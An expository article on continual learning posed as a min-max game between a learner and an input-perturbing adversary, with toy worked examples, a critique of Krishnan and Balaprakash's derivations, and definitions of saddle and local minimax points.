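# Continual Learning as a Game Between a Learner and an Input-Perturbing Adversary: Min-Max Objectives and Their Convergence

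## Continual learning, adversarial perturbations and zero-sum games

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in stages and change in character from stage to stage. For example, a photo classifier that learned lions last month may have to learn domestic cats this month while still recognising lions. Some researchers study this process as a game between a learner, who chooses the model's parameters θ to lower a cost f(θ, δ), and an adversary, who chooses a perturbation δ of the model's inputs to raise the same cost. The adversary may be a real attacker or a procedure that the learner runs on its own data to prepare for tasks it has not yet met. Most of the theory concerns whether the game converges and, if so, where.

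### Learning one task after another

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) identifies two defining features of continual learning: the data distribution changes over time, and new learning should add to old knowledge without overwriting it. Most experiments divide the data stream into separate tasks. Split MNIST, a common test, divides a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. While the model trains on one pair, it cannot access the earlier pairs, apart from any examples it has stored.

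The test has three versions. In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task's identity with each test image, so it only has to choose between two digits. In domain-incremental learning, the model does not receive the task's identity and does not need it, because the inputs change between tasks but the model always decides whether an image shows the first or second digit of its pair. In class-incremental learning, the model must also work out the task, so it has to choose among all ten digits.

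Forgetting is the rise in loss on earlier tasks after training on later ones. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that it might be mild, because the many small parameter changes made for a new task could largely cancel out in their effect on old ones. But van de Ven and colleagues recount that in experiments around 1990, simple networks forgot an old task after only a little training on a new one, far faster than people do. The phenomenon has been called "catastrophic" forgetting ever since.

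A toy model with two weights, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), is enough to show the mechanism. Let task 1 be lions and task 2 be cats, and give them the losses

L₁(θ) = (θ₁ − 1)² and L₂(θ) = (θ₁ + θ₂ − 3)².

Suppose training on lions ends at (1, 0), where L₁ is zero. The gradient of L₂ is the same for both weights, so gradient descent on cats raises them equally and stops at (2, 1). L₂ has fallen from 4 to 0, and L₁ has risen from 0 to 1. Along the way, the gradients of the two losses point in opposing directions. At (1.5, 0.5), for example, the gradient of L₁ is (1, 0) and that of L₂ is (−2, −2). *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) gives this opposition of gradients as the general cause of forgetting. Yet the model can fit both tasks, since both losses are zero at (1, 2), but nothing in L₂ favors that point over (2, 1). Similarly, real networks can often learn two tasks from interleaved data even though they forget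 the first when trained on the tasks in sequence.

The most common remedy is a replay memory, a store of examples from earlier tasks that the learner mixes into later training. In the toy model this means descending on L₁ + L₂, which leads to (1, 2). A real memory holds only part of the old data, so the replayed loss approximates the old one, as *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025) points out. Storing everything would avoid the approximation, but the memory and computation required would grow with every task.

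Another remedy charges the learner for moving its old weights. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the general form. After task t the learner picks the θ that minimises

L_t(θ) + ½ (θ − θ_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (θ − θ_{t−1}),

where θ_{t−1} holds the weights from before the task and the matrix H_t sets the price of each movement. If every weight carries the same price, say 4, the toy model stops at (1.5, 0.5). Forgetting drops from 1 to 0.25, but the loss on cats is stuck at 1. A higher price would only freeze the model sooner, and for this reason *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) rejects uniform penalties. The price has to follow the importance of each weight to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues built elastic weight consolidation on that idea in *Overcoming catastrophic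 forgetting in neural networks* (2016); the penalty acts like a spring that holds important weights near their old values. With a price of 2 on θ₁ and nothing on θ₂, the toy penalty equals L₁ exactly, and the learner finds (1, 2) without storing a single lion.

*Formalizing the Generalization-Forgetting Trade-Off in Continual Learning* (Krishnan and Balaprakash, 2021) compared many methods for training real networks on the class-incremental version of Split MNIST. Training with no protection against forgetting and elastic weight consolidation both scored 19.7%, about what a model would get if it knew only the last two digits it was trained on. Plain replay scored 90.9%. In the easier task-incremental version, all three scored above 95%.

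These remedies all face the stability-plasticity trade-off. *FIRE* (2026) defines stability as a model's ability to preserve what it has learned, and plasticity as its ability to adapt to new tasks. The uniform penalty trades one for the other. As the penalty's weight rises from zero, the toy model's solution moves from (2, 1), which fits cats but forgets lions, back to (1, 0), which fits lions but not cats. Better methods can avoid part of this trade-off when some θ works for both tasks. If the tasks conflict, no such θ exists and the learner has to decide how much each task counts.

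### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input chosen to make the model do badly. A perturbation budget limits the size of this change. Without one, the adversary could replace a picture of a lion with one of a cat, and "lion" would no longer be the correct label. A common budget lets each coordinate of the input (each pixel, for an image) change by at most ε.

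Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1) and answers +1 when w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input x = (1, 1) has true label +1. The margin, meaning the label times w·x, is 2 − 1 = 1, so the classifier is correct. The adversary can move each coordinate by up to 0.4. It lowers the coordinate with the positive weight and raises the one with the negative weight, which gives δ = (−0.4, 0.4) and moves the input to (0.6, 1.4). The margin becomes 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the classifier wrongly answers −1.

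In general, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that is 0.4 · 3 = 1.2, and any budget above 1/3 would have been enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this rule to explain why high-dimensional inputs are so easy to attack. The budget per coordinate stays fixed while the sum grows with the number of coordinates, so many small changes add up to a large one. Their linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range.

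Random noise of the same size is much weaker than an adversarial perturbation. Of the four ways to move both coordinates of the small example by exactly 0.4, only one flips the label, and with more coordinates the random changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on noise would protect a neural network. Under attack, the network's error rate was 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random noise, and 17.9% after training on adversarial examples. This is a good reason to model the perturbation as an opponent's move rather than as random noise.

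The standard way to build that opponent into training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let S be the set of perturbations within the budget and L(θ, x, y) the loss on input x with label y. The learner solves

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over examples. The inner maximum is the problem of attacking a given model, and the outer minimum is the problem of training a model to withstand the attack. Since the adversary may choose a different perturbation for each example, δ in f(θ, δ) stands for the whole collection of them, and the average above is the worst-case cost Φ(θ) = max_δ f(θ, δ). If Φ(θ) is close to zero, practically no perturbation in S fools the model. Nothing follows about perturbations outside S, and for a neural network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly,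 so in practice training relies on an estimate of it.

The computation is easy for the linear classifier. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)), the example above has a loss of 0.31 when clean and 0.80 under the worst perturbation. Weights of (2, 0) would leave a margin of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 after the best attack, so on this one example the robust learner is better off ignoring the second coordinate.

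### Who moves first

A two-player game consists of two players, the moves available to each, and a loss for each player that depends on both moves. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A single function f(θ, δ) then gives both the learner's loss and the adversary's gain. A best reply to an opponent's move is a move that gives the player the lowest possible loss against it. For example, the perturbation (−0.4, 0.4) is the adversary's best reply to the weights (2, −1).

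In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, the leader commits first and the follower responds knowing the leader's choice. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that adversarial training is a leader-follower game because the learner picks a classifier and the adversary then picks noise to undermine that classifier. A learner that leads should expect a best reply to whatever it chooses, so it minimises Φ(θ), and its loss is min_θ max_δ f(θ, δ). If the adversary led, the learner's loss would be max_δ min_θ f(θ, δ).

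The second amount never exceeds the first. For any fixed pair (θ′, δ′),

min_θ f(θ, δ′) ≤ f(θ′, δ′) ≤ max_δ f(θ′, δ).

The left side does not involve θ′ and the right side does not involve δ′, so choosing δ′ to make the left side as large as possible and θ′ to make the right side as small as possible gives

max_δ min_θ f(θ, δ) ≤ min_θ max_δ f(θ, δ).

Committing first can therefore hurt a player but never help. The difference in loss between the two orders of play can be large, as it is for sin(θ + δ), a function Jin and colleagues use for a related purpose. If the learner commits to θ first, the adversary can always choose δ to raise the loss to its maximum of 1, whereas if the adversary commits first, the learner can lower the loss to its minimum of −1.

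The two values are equal for some games, notably those where the sets of moves are closed, bounded and convex, and f is convex in θ and concave in δ (bowl-shaped for the learner and dome-shaped for the adversary). Moving first is then no disadvantage, and the solution is a saddle point, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing only their own. For a neural network, f generally has neither shape. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* that the two values usually differ in the games they cover.

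### The gradient method

The basic method for playing such a game by computer is gradient descent ascent. At step k both players look at the current pair and move at once:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − α ∇_θ f(θ_k, δ_k)

δ_{k+1} = δ_k + τα ∇_δ f(θ_k, δ_k)

Here ∇_θ and ∇_δ are the gradients with respect to each player's variables, α is the learner's step size, and τ is the timescale ratio, the adversary's step size divided by the learner's. If a step takes δ outside the budget, the adversary moves it back to the nearest allowed point. When the weights are (2, −1), the ascent direction is proportional to (−2, 1), so repeated steps move δ to the corner (−0.4, 0.4), where it stays.

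Buchanan and colleagues derive the rule from a slower procedure for descending on Φ. If the adversary has a single best reply to θ, then under suitable smoothness conditions, the gradient of Φ equals the gradient of f in θ with that reply held fixed, by Danskin's theorem. The adversary could therefore take many ascent steps to approach its best reply before the learner takes one descent step. This takes a lot of computation, and a large τ imitates it by letting the adversary move faster within a single joint update. Convergence is not guaranteed in general, because each player's step changes the function the other is optimizing.

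### Three kinds of adversary

Different adversaries lead to different games. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning partly by when they happen. Data poisoning inserts or modifies training examples, while evasion modifies the inputs to an already trained model. A continual learner can also create its own adversary. Krishnan and Balaprakash have the learner simulate the most disruptive change of task it might face next, because the real next task is still unknown.

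| Adversary | What it may change | When | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated next task | Inputs in the current batch, where new examples sit beside replayed ones | During training, inside the learner's own algorithm | The largest cost a change of task could bring, so that the learner can adapt to it |
| Attacker of the trained model | Each input at test time, within the set S | After training | Wrong predictions |
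| Poisoner of training data | Inputs and labels of the tasks it attacks, up to a budget for each | Before the learner trains on an attacked task | The highest excess loss over all tasks so far |

The poisoner's row follows Hu and Duan, who give their adversary knowledge of the current model and dataset. Its budget limits the number of tasks it may attack and the average squared size of the perturbation on each. In their game, the learner chooses the penalty matrix H_t, the adversary poisons the data, and training on the poisoned data determines θ, so the learner does not choose θ directly.

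The order of moves is less clear for the simulated task. Krishnan and Balaprakash describe the adversary as the leader and the learner as a follower who knows the leader's move, yet they set out to solve min_θ max_δ, in which the learner commits first. Either order can be defended, since a new task arrives before the learner adapts to it, but the old parameters are also applied to that task before any adaptation. The two orders can have different values, though, so a learner that does well moving second is not guaranteed to do well moving first.

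## How continual learning is written as a cost game

Krishnan and Balaprakash (2021) start their derivation with only a learner, whose objective is to keep total cost low over the model's whole life. They add the adversary late in the derivation, when the calculation requires data from a task that has not yet arrived.

### The cost of a task and the cost of a lifetime

Let ℓ_τ be the loss on task τ. When task k arrives, the learner's cost is

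J_k(θ_k) = γ_k ℓ_k + Σ_{τ=0}^{k−1} γ_τ ℓ_τ.

The first term is the loss on the new task, and the sum adds the weighted losses on the old tasks, all evaluated at the current parameters θ_k. The weight γ_τ sets how much task τ counts. In practice, the learner estimates the losses on old tasks from its replay memory.

The lifetime cost adds up these costs from task k to the last task K:

V_k = Σ_{τ=k}^{K} β_τ J_τ(θ_τ), with each β_τ between 0 and 1.

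Here the learner chooses a sequence of parameters, one θ_τ for each stage, and V_k* is the lowest total it can reach. If lions come first, cats second and dogs third, the lifetime cost includes the loss on lions three times, the loss on cats twice and the loss on dogs once.

In *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025) explain why the cost should include future tasks. Each task has a region of parameter space where the model does well on it. Training on the first task ends at a point in that task's region, and training on the second task starts there. The distance from this point to the overlap of the two regions affects how well the learner can do on both tasks, so some solutions to the first task are better starting points than others.

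The formula for V_k does not contain this dependence, as the toy model of lions and cats shows. With J₁ = L₁ and J₂ = L₁ + L₂, a learner that picks (1, 0) for the first stage and (1, 2) for the second has a lifetime cost of zero. So does a learner that picks (1, 2) both times, although only the second learner prepared for cats in advance. Each J_τ depends only on its own θ_τ, which the learner may choose freely, so V_k* is just the sum of the separate minima. Linking the stages requires a rule for how far the parameters can move between tasks, such as a fixed number of gradient steps. Krishnan and Balaprakash clearly have a learner of that kind in mind, but their definition omits the rule, which causes a problem when they differentiate V_k*.

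### Why the tasks cannot all count equally

J_k may grow without bound as the number of tasks increases. In Lemma 1, Krishnan and Balaprakash set every γ_τ to 1 and assume each task leaves a loss of at least ε > 0. Then J_k is at least (k + 1)ε. With ε = 0.01, the cost is at least 10 after a thousand tasks.

Corollary 1 states that if no loss exceeds L and the weights add up to at most M, then J_k never exceeds LM. For instance, the weights γ_τ = 1/2^τ add up to less than 2, so J_k stays below 2L. Weights that shrink towards zero are not always enough, because the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. The corollary also states that J_k converges, because each task adds a positive amount to a bounded sum. This requires the old losses to stay fixed. If they change as the learner updates θ, J_k can keep rising and falling without exceeding LM.

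With weights that shrink in order of arrival, such as γ_τ = 1/2^τ, the first task counts fully and the eleventh counts 1/1024, so the learner would soon stop learning anything new. *Meta Continual Learning via Dynamic Programming* (Krishnan and Balaprakash, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, notes that a typical learner gives recent tasks larger weights, but the weights in its lemma also decrease with arrival time. A learner can avoid the problem by resetting the weights at every stage, with 1 for the newest task, 1/2 for the one before it, and so on. The cost still stays below 2L.

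A model with a loss of exactly 0.01 on every task performs equally well on all of them, but its J_k still diverges as the number of tasks grows. Lemma 1 therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that nobody can guarantee equal performance on an infinite number of tasks. Dividing J_k by the number of tasks would stop the divergence without changing which θ is best. The paper also compares the lemma with a proof by Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, but that proof is about the computation needed to find a good solution, while the lemma is about the size of a sum.

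More direct evidence that a fixed network struggles as tasks accumulate comes from Chakraborty and Raghavan, who trained language models with 8 million and 134 million parameters on encyclopedia text, code, scientific papers and books, in that order. The forgetting cost rose as new collections arrived, even when a fifth of the training data came from earlier ones, though it was lower for the larger model. They also prove that a measure built from the lowest reachable J_k diverges if every task differs from the previous one by at least a fixed amount. The proof assumes that the gradient of the cost stays above a fixed size even at the optimal parameters, whereas at an ordinary smooth minimum it would be zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof, though four collections can show only a rise, not divergence.

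### From a lifetime to a single step

The learner cannot compute V_k*, because J_{k+1} and all later costs depend on data that do not exist yet. Krishnan and Balaprakash turn to dynamic programming, a method for solving a decision problem with many stages one stage at a time. It rests on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the first decision of an optimal plan, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the situation it leaves behind. The lifetime cost therefore splits into the cost of the present stage and the best cost of the rest:

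V_k* = min_{θ_k} [ β_k J_k(θ_k) + V_{k+1}* ].

V_{k+1}* still lies in the future. The authors estimate it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which means that they start from V_k* and follow its slopes. The best cost can change because the parameters move by Δθ, because the inputs change by δ = x_{k+1} − x_k, or because the task number goes up by one:

V_{k+1}* ≈ V_k* + ⟨∇_θ V_k*, Δθ⟩ + ⟨∇_x V_k*, δ⟩ + ΔV_k*.

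The angle brackets mean that matching coordinates are multiplied and the products added, and ΔV_k* is the change that comes from the task number alone. Now put this estimate into Bellman's equation. V_k* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves Proposition 1:

ΔV_k* = −min_θ H(θ, δ), where

H(θ, δ) = β_k J_k(θ) + ⟨∇_θ V_k*, Δθ⟩ + ⟨∇_x V_k*, δ⟩.

H replaces f(θ, δ) in this game. Its first term is the combined cost of the new and old tasks. The second is the effect of the learner's parameter change on the lifetime cost, and the third is the effect of the change in inputs on that same cost.

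The 2020 version did the same calculation in continuous time, which gave the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a standard tool of optimal control, with an extra term for the arrival of a new task. That version had no adversary, only a learner that minimised. The input term was outside the minimum because the learner cannot influence which task comes next.

The derivation uses a first-order expansion, which is accurate for small changes, but the change from one task to the next may be large. Krishnan and Balaprakash acknowledged this in 2020. Their stability theorem assumes that the size of the input change times the size of the cost's gradient with respect to the inputs is less than 1. They said a switch from images to text would violate this assumption.

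The second term of H has a different problem. V_k* is already minimized over θ_k, so, taken literally, it does not depend on θ_k and its gradient with respect to θ_k is zero. The term makes sense only if V_k* means the lowest cost the learner can reach from its current parameters, which requires the missing rule for how the learner moves between tasks.

The paper aims to keep ΔV_k* close to zero, since a new task then leaves the existing solution intact, and says that minimising H achieves this. But by Proposition 1, ΔV_k* is minus the minimum of H, so it is zero only if that minimum is zero, which the algebra does not ensure. In a run on digits with scrambled pixels, the estimate of the sum did return to zero after each disturbance.

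### Preparing for the worst next task

The third term of H contains x_{k+1}, the inputs of the next task. A continual learner usually doesn't know how likely each possible task is, so it can't average over them. Krishnan and Balaprakash have it prepare for the worst case instead. Their procedure holds θ fixed, starts from the current batch of new and replayed examples, and repeatedly changes the inputs in the direction that raises H. The altered batch represents the most disruptive task that could come next.

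This turns the minimisation into a min-max problem. For any change δ within the allowed set,

min_θ H(θ, δ) ≤ min_θ max_{δ′} H(θ, δ′).

The right side is the lowest worst-case cost Φ(θ) that the learner can reach. If the real next task lies in the allowed set, H cannot exceed Φ(θ) when that task arrives. The drawback is that a cautious learner may put effort into preparing for a change of task that never happens.

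The guarantee depends heavily on the set of allowed changes. As written, H is linear in δ, so its gradient is ∇_x V_k* at every δ. Gradient ascent on H never reaches a peak and continues to the edge of the set. If each input coordinate may change by up to ε, the worst value of the third term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of that gradient's coordinates, the same rule as for the linear classifier. Without a limit on the changes, the worst value is infinite unless the gradient is zero. The paper assumes a closed and bounded set of changes, but in its algorithm the number and size of the ascent steps set the limit in practice.

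This adversary also cannot imitate every kind of task, because it changes inputs but not labels. It can distort a picture of a lion but cannot introduce dogs as a new category. The subtraction x_{k+1} − x_k raises a similar difficulty, since it requires choosing which picture of a lion to subtract from which picture of a cat. The simulated task therefore seems a better model of domain-incremental learning, where the inputs change but the set of labels stays the same, than of class-incremental learning, where new labels appear.

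### What each player controls

The adversary controls the input change δ and the learner controls the parameters θ, but neither can change the network's architecture. Hahn and Raghavan (2026), in *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning*, regard a fixed architecture as a serious restriction, because the region of parameters that works for every task can shrink as different tasks accumulate. Their method searches for the number of neurons for each task and sets the weights by dynamic programming over all tasks. They report performance up to a hundred times better than with a fixed architecture. Both levels of their two-level problem are minimisations, so it is not a game against an adversary.

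In each round of the 2021 game, the adversary first takes several ascent steps on δ, and the learner then updates θ. The adversary uses these steps to search for the worst inputs for the learner's current θ, so it is still responding to the learner, as min_θ max_δ H(θ, δ) requires.

The terms of H do not separate generalisation, meaning adaptation to a new task, from forgetting as cleanly as the 2021 paper suggests. It describes the first and third terms as measuring generalisation and the second as measuring forgetting, so that the adversary maximises generalisation and the learner minimises forgetting. But the first term, J_k, already contains every old loss, so it rises when the model forgets. The adversary alters replayed examples as well as new ones, and the learner minimises the whole of H, including the loss on the new task. The 2020 version used J for the cost of the old tasks and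 J_N for the cost of the new one, and the 2021 version merged them.

### A cost the learner can compute

Nobody can evaluate H directly, because its gradient terms require the unknown V_k*. Proposition 2 replaces them with differences that the learner can measure:

H(θ, δ) ≤ β_k J_k(θ) + [J_k(θ′) − J_k(θ)] + [J_k^δ(θ) − J_k(θ)].

Here θ′ stands for the parameters after a few trial steps of gradient descent, and J_k^δ is the cost on the inputs the adversary has changed.

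We can work this out with a one-parameter model, y = θx, with θ = 0.8. The memory holds one old sample with input 1 and target 1, and the new task has one sample with input 1 and target 0. The model fits the old sample best at θ = 1 and the new one at θ = 0. The loss is the squared error, and all weights are 1.

The gradient of J_k at 0.8 is 2(0.8 − 1) + 2(0.8) = 1.2. One trial step of size 0.1 moves the parameter by −0.12, to θ′ = 0.68. The adversary may change each input by 0.1. It lowers the old input to 0.9, which moves the prediction further below 1, and raises the new input to 1.1, which moves the prediction further above 0.

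| | Loss at θ = 0.8 | After the trial step, θ′ = 0.68 | Changed inputs, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sample | 0.0400 | 0.1024 | 0.0784 |
| New sample | 0.6400 | 0.4624 | 0.7744 |
| Total | 0.6800 | 0.5648 | 0.8528 |

The three terms are 0.68, then 0.5648 − 0.68 = −0.1152, then 0.8528 − 0.68 = +0.1728. They sum to 0.7376.

The labels fit these numbers poorly. The trial step raises the loss on the old sample from 0.04 to 0.1024, but the "forgetting" term is −0.1152, which suggests an improvement. The term is negative only because the loss on the new sample falls by more than the loss on the old one rises. Of the +0.1728 that the adversary adds, 0.0384 comes from the old sample.

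The way the formula combines the costs also matters. With β_k = 1 it simplifies to J_k(θ′) + J_k^δ(θ) − J_k(θ), so the cost at the current parameters enters with a minus sign. For any θ between 0 and 1 the adversary's best reply is the same as above, and the expression becomes

0.74θ² − 0.52θ + 0.68,

which is lowest at θ ≈ 0.35. Minimising J_k alone would give 0.5, halfway between the two samples, and minimising the cost on the changed inputs alone would give about 0.45. So the adversary accounts for only a third or so of the shift towards the new sample. The rest comes from adding the trial-step cost and subtracting the current one.

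The right side of Proposition 2 is also not always an upper bound on H. The proof assumes that ∇_θ V_k* is at most ∇_θ J_k and multiplies both by Δθ, which reverses the inequality when Δθ is negative. In the example, Δθ is −0.12 and the gradient of J_k is 1.2. If the gradient of V_k* is 0.5, which satisfies the assumption, the true second term of H is 0.5 · (−0.12) = −0.06. The proposition replaces it with −0.1152, which is lower. The same can happen in the third term when the adversary lowers an input.

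Krishnan and Balaprakash call the result an approximation and warn that the finite differences may introduce an error. The reversed inequality is a separate problem, because a learner that lowers the computable expression may not lower H. It is therefore safer to treat the expression and H as different costs, and hence as different games. This distinction matters for Krishnan and Balaprakash's two theorems on the existence and stability of a balance point, their name for a local saddle point between generalisation and forgetting.

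### The version for sequences of graphs

*Learning Continually on a Sequence of Graphs* (Raghavan and Balaprakash, 2023) extended the game to graph data. (Raghavan had signed the earlier papers as R. Krishnan.) A graph is a set of points, or vertices, some of which are joined by edges. For example, the vertices can be scientific papers and the edges the citations between them. A new task can add vertices and edges or change their features. The paper describes these changes with vertex-edge random graphs, which are probability distributions over graphs whose vertex and edge features vary at random over time.

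Tasks now arrive in continuous time, so integrals replace the sums. The cost J_t is the integral of the loss from time 0 to t, and the lifetime cost is the integral of J from t to the end of the model's life. This version omits the weights γ, which does no harm over a finite life, but over an infinite one the divergence of Lemma 1 would return. Bellman's principle and a Taylor expansion again give an equation for how the best lifetime cost changes, with a new term for the change in edge features. The equation at first includes the higher-order remainder, which is later assumed to be small. Without the edges and the remainder, it reduces to the earlier equation. The algorithm itself uses discrete tasks again.

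The adversary gains more moves. It now chooses a change in the vertex features x, a change in the edge features φ and a change in the model's own weights, so δ = (δ_x, δ_φ, δ_θ). In the 2021 game the weight change in H was the learner's trial step, which lowered the cost. In the graph game it belongs to the adversary, who uses it to raise the cost. The computable expression changes as well. The learner minimises the largest value, over δ, of

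J(x, φ, θ) + β₁ J(x + δ_x, φ, θ) + β₂ J(x, φ + δ_φ, θ) + β₃ J(x, φ, θ + δ_θ).

Every cost now has a plus sign. We can see the effect in the one-parameter model by leaving out the edges, setting the remaining weights to 1, and letting the adversary change θ by up to 0.1. At θ = 0.8, the adversary's best choice is to raise the parameter to 0.9, and the expression equals 0.68 + 0.8528 + 0.82 = 2.3528. The expression's worst-case value is lowest at θ = 0.5, the same compromise that J_k alone would give. The 2021 expression led to 0.35, so two formulations presented as one theory give different parameters for the same two samples.

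The new bound needs its own strong assumption, that the best lifetime cost never exceeds the current cost J for any inputs. But with discrete tasks, the lifetime cost includes the lowest possible J for the present task plus the costs of all later tasks. The assumption can therefore hold while the model is poorly trained, but it fails as training brings J close to its minimum, unless the later tasks have zero cost.

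The graph paper also seeks a different solution, a local minimax point instead of the 2021 paper's saddle point. It equates this point with a Stackelberg equilibrium. For zero-sum games, Buchanan and colleagues define that equilibrium as a pair in which θ* minimises the worst-case cost Φ(θ) and δ* is a best reply to θ*, so the learner leads. The algorithm approximates the adversary's reply by taking several ascent steps for each of the learner's descent steps (ten in the vertex-classification experiments). However, Buchanan and colleagues' definition requires θ* to be the best of all allowed θ, while a local minimax point only has to be the best among nearby points.

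## Saddle points, local minimax points and ordinary local optima

A saddle point and a local minimax point can differ even when each player controls a single number, because only the definition of a local minimax point assumes that the adversary responds when the learner moves. Both differ from a local minimum, the goal of ordinary training.

### From a local minimum to a local minimax point

In ordinary training the learner lowers a single cost L(θ). A point θ* is a local minimum if

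L(θ*) ≤ L(θ) for every θ near θ*.

In ordinary minimization, no adversary responds to the learner's choice, so the learner can compare two points by evaluating L at both. In a game, the loss after moving to θ also depends on what the adversary does next.

The weakest condition on a pair (θ*, δ*) ignores this question. The pair is a stationary point if both gradients are zero:

∇_θ f(θ*, δ*) = 0 and ∇_δ f(θ*, δ*) = 0.

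At a stationary point, neither player gains to first order from a small move. But gradients are zero at both maxima and minima, so a stationary point may be the worst point for either player.

The condition also needs adjusting at the edge of a budget. The attack on the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) ended at the corner (−0.4, 0.4), where the adversary's gradient was not zero but pointed out of the allowed set. For closed convex sets, Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, use the inequality

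⟨∇_θ f, θ − θ*⟩ ≥ 0 ≥ ⟨∇_δ f, δ − δ*⟩ for all allowed θ and δ,

with both gradients taken at (θ*, δ*). It means that no allowed direction helps either player to first order. If the sets are also bounded, at least one such pair always exists, as Jiang and Chen (2022) note in *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks*.

A global saddle point satisfies

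f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ f(θ, δ*) for all θ and δ.

In the left inequality, the perturbation varies while the learner's parameters are fixed at θ*, and in the right inequality, the parameters vary while the perturbation is fixed at δ*. A point that satisfies both is called a Nash equilibrium in game theory. For a local saddle point, the inequalities only have to hold for θ near θ* and δ near δ*.

A global minimax point drops the assumption that the adversary stays put:

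f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ max_δ′ f(θ, δ′) for all θ and δ.

The right side is now the worst-case cost Φ(θ), so θ* minimises Φ and δ* is a best reply to θ*. Every global saddle point is a global minimax point, because the cost at (θ, δ*) is never more than Φ(θ). The converse fails even for the cost θδ with both variables unconstrained. Zhang and colleagues point out that every pair (0, δ) is a global minimax point of this game, since Φ is zero at θ = 0 and infinite elsewhere. Only (0, 0) is a saddle point. At (0, 1), for example, the learner could lower the cost by making θ negative if the adversary stayed at 1.

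Jin and colleagues show that a global minimax point exists whenever f is continuous and both sets of moves are closed and bounded. Finding one is NP-hard in general, however, so they propose a local version. A pair is a local minimax point if there is a radius r₀ > 0 and a function h(r), shrinking to zero as r does, such that for every r ≤ r₀

f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ max f(θ, δ′) over δ′ within h(r) of δ*,

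for all θ within r of θ* and all δ within r of δ*.

The function h lets the adversary move farther than the learner, which it may need to do to cancel the learner's gain. Zhang and colleagues give the example of −θ² + θδ³ at the origin. If the learner moves to θ = 0.001 and the adversary may move only 0.001, the cost stays below zero, its value at the origin, so the learner has gained. If the adversary may move 0.1, θδ³ reaches 0.000001, which cancels −θ² exactly. With h(r) equal to the cube root of r, the origin meets the definition of a local minimax point.

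Jin and colleagues also give an equivalent definition closer to ordinary minimisation, in which the learner locally minimises an objective that already includes the adversary's nearby replies. Let Φ_ε(θ) be the highest value of f the adversary can reach at θ while staying within ε of δ*. For a continuous f, (θ*, δ*) is a local minimax point exactly when δ* is a local best reply to θ* and θ* is a local minimum of Φ_ε for every small enough ε > 0.

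### Two meanings of "saddle point"

In ordinary minimisation, a saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero but the cost has neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. The cost L(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁² − θ₂² has one at the origin. The learner should not stop there, because it can still lower the cost by changing θ₂.

If the adversary controls the second variable instead, the game is θ² − δ². The surface is the same, but the origin is now the solution. The learner can only change θ, which would raise the loss, and the adversary can only change δ, which would lower it.

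A saddle-shaped surface does not guarantee a saddle point of the game. The cost −θ² + 5θδ − δ² rises from the origin along the line δ = θ, where it equals 3θ², and falls along δ = −θ, where it equals −7θ², so the origin is a saddle point in the ordinary sense. But the learner controls only θ. If the adversary stays at δ = 0, the cost is −θ², and the learner can lower it by moving away from the origin. The origin is therefore not a saddle point of the game.

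### Tests with second derivatives

The second derivatives at a stationary point usually determine which kind of solution it is. f_θθ is the curvature in the learner's variables, f_δδ is the curvature in the adversary's, and f_θδ is how each player's gradient changes when the other moves. With several variables these are matrices, and "positive" means that the cost curves upward in every direction.

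A stationary point is a local saddle point if f_θθ is positive definite and f_δδ is negative definite. The mixed block f_θδ does not enter this condition, because the definition changes one player's variable while holding the other's fixed. Conversely, at any local saddle point in the interior of the domain, f_θθ is positive semidefinite and f_δδ is negative semidefinite.

For a local minimax point, it is enough that f_δδ is negative and that

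f_θθ − f_θδ f_δδ⁻¹ f_δθ

is positive. This expression is a Schur complement. To see where it comes from, let each player control one number and measure θ and δ from the stationary point. To second order, the cost changes by

½ f_θθ θ² + f_θδ θδ + ½ f_δδ δ².

For a given θ, the adversary's best reply is δ = −(f_θδ / f_δδ) θ. Substituting it leaves

½ (f_θθ − f_θδ² / f_δδ) θ².

The Schur complement is therefore the curvature the learner faces once the adversary has replied. It equals the second derivative of Φ when f is smooth and strongly concave in δ, a fact that Luo, Li and Chen (2021) use in *Finding Second-Order Stationary Points in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*. Because f_δδ is negative, the reply can only add to f_θθ, so a pair that passes the test for a saddle point also passes this one.

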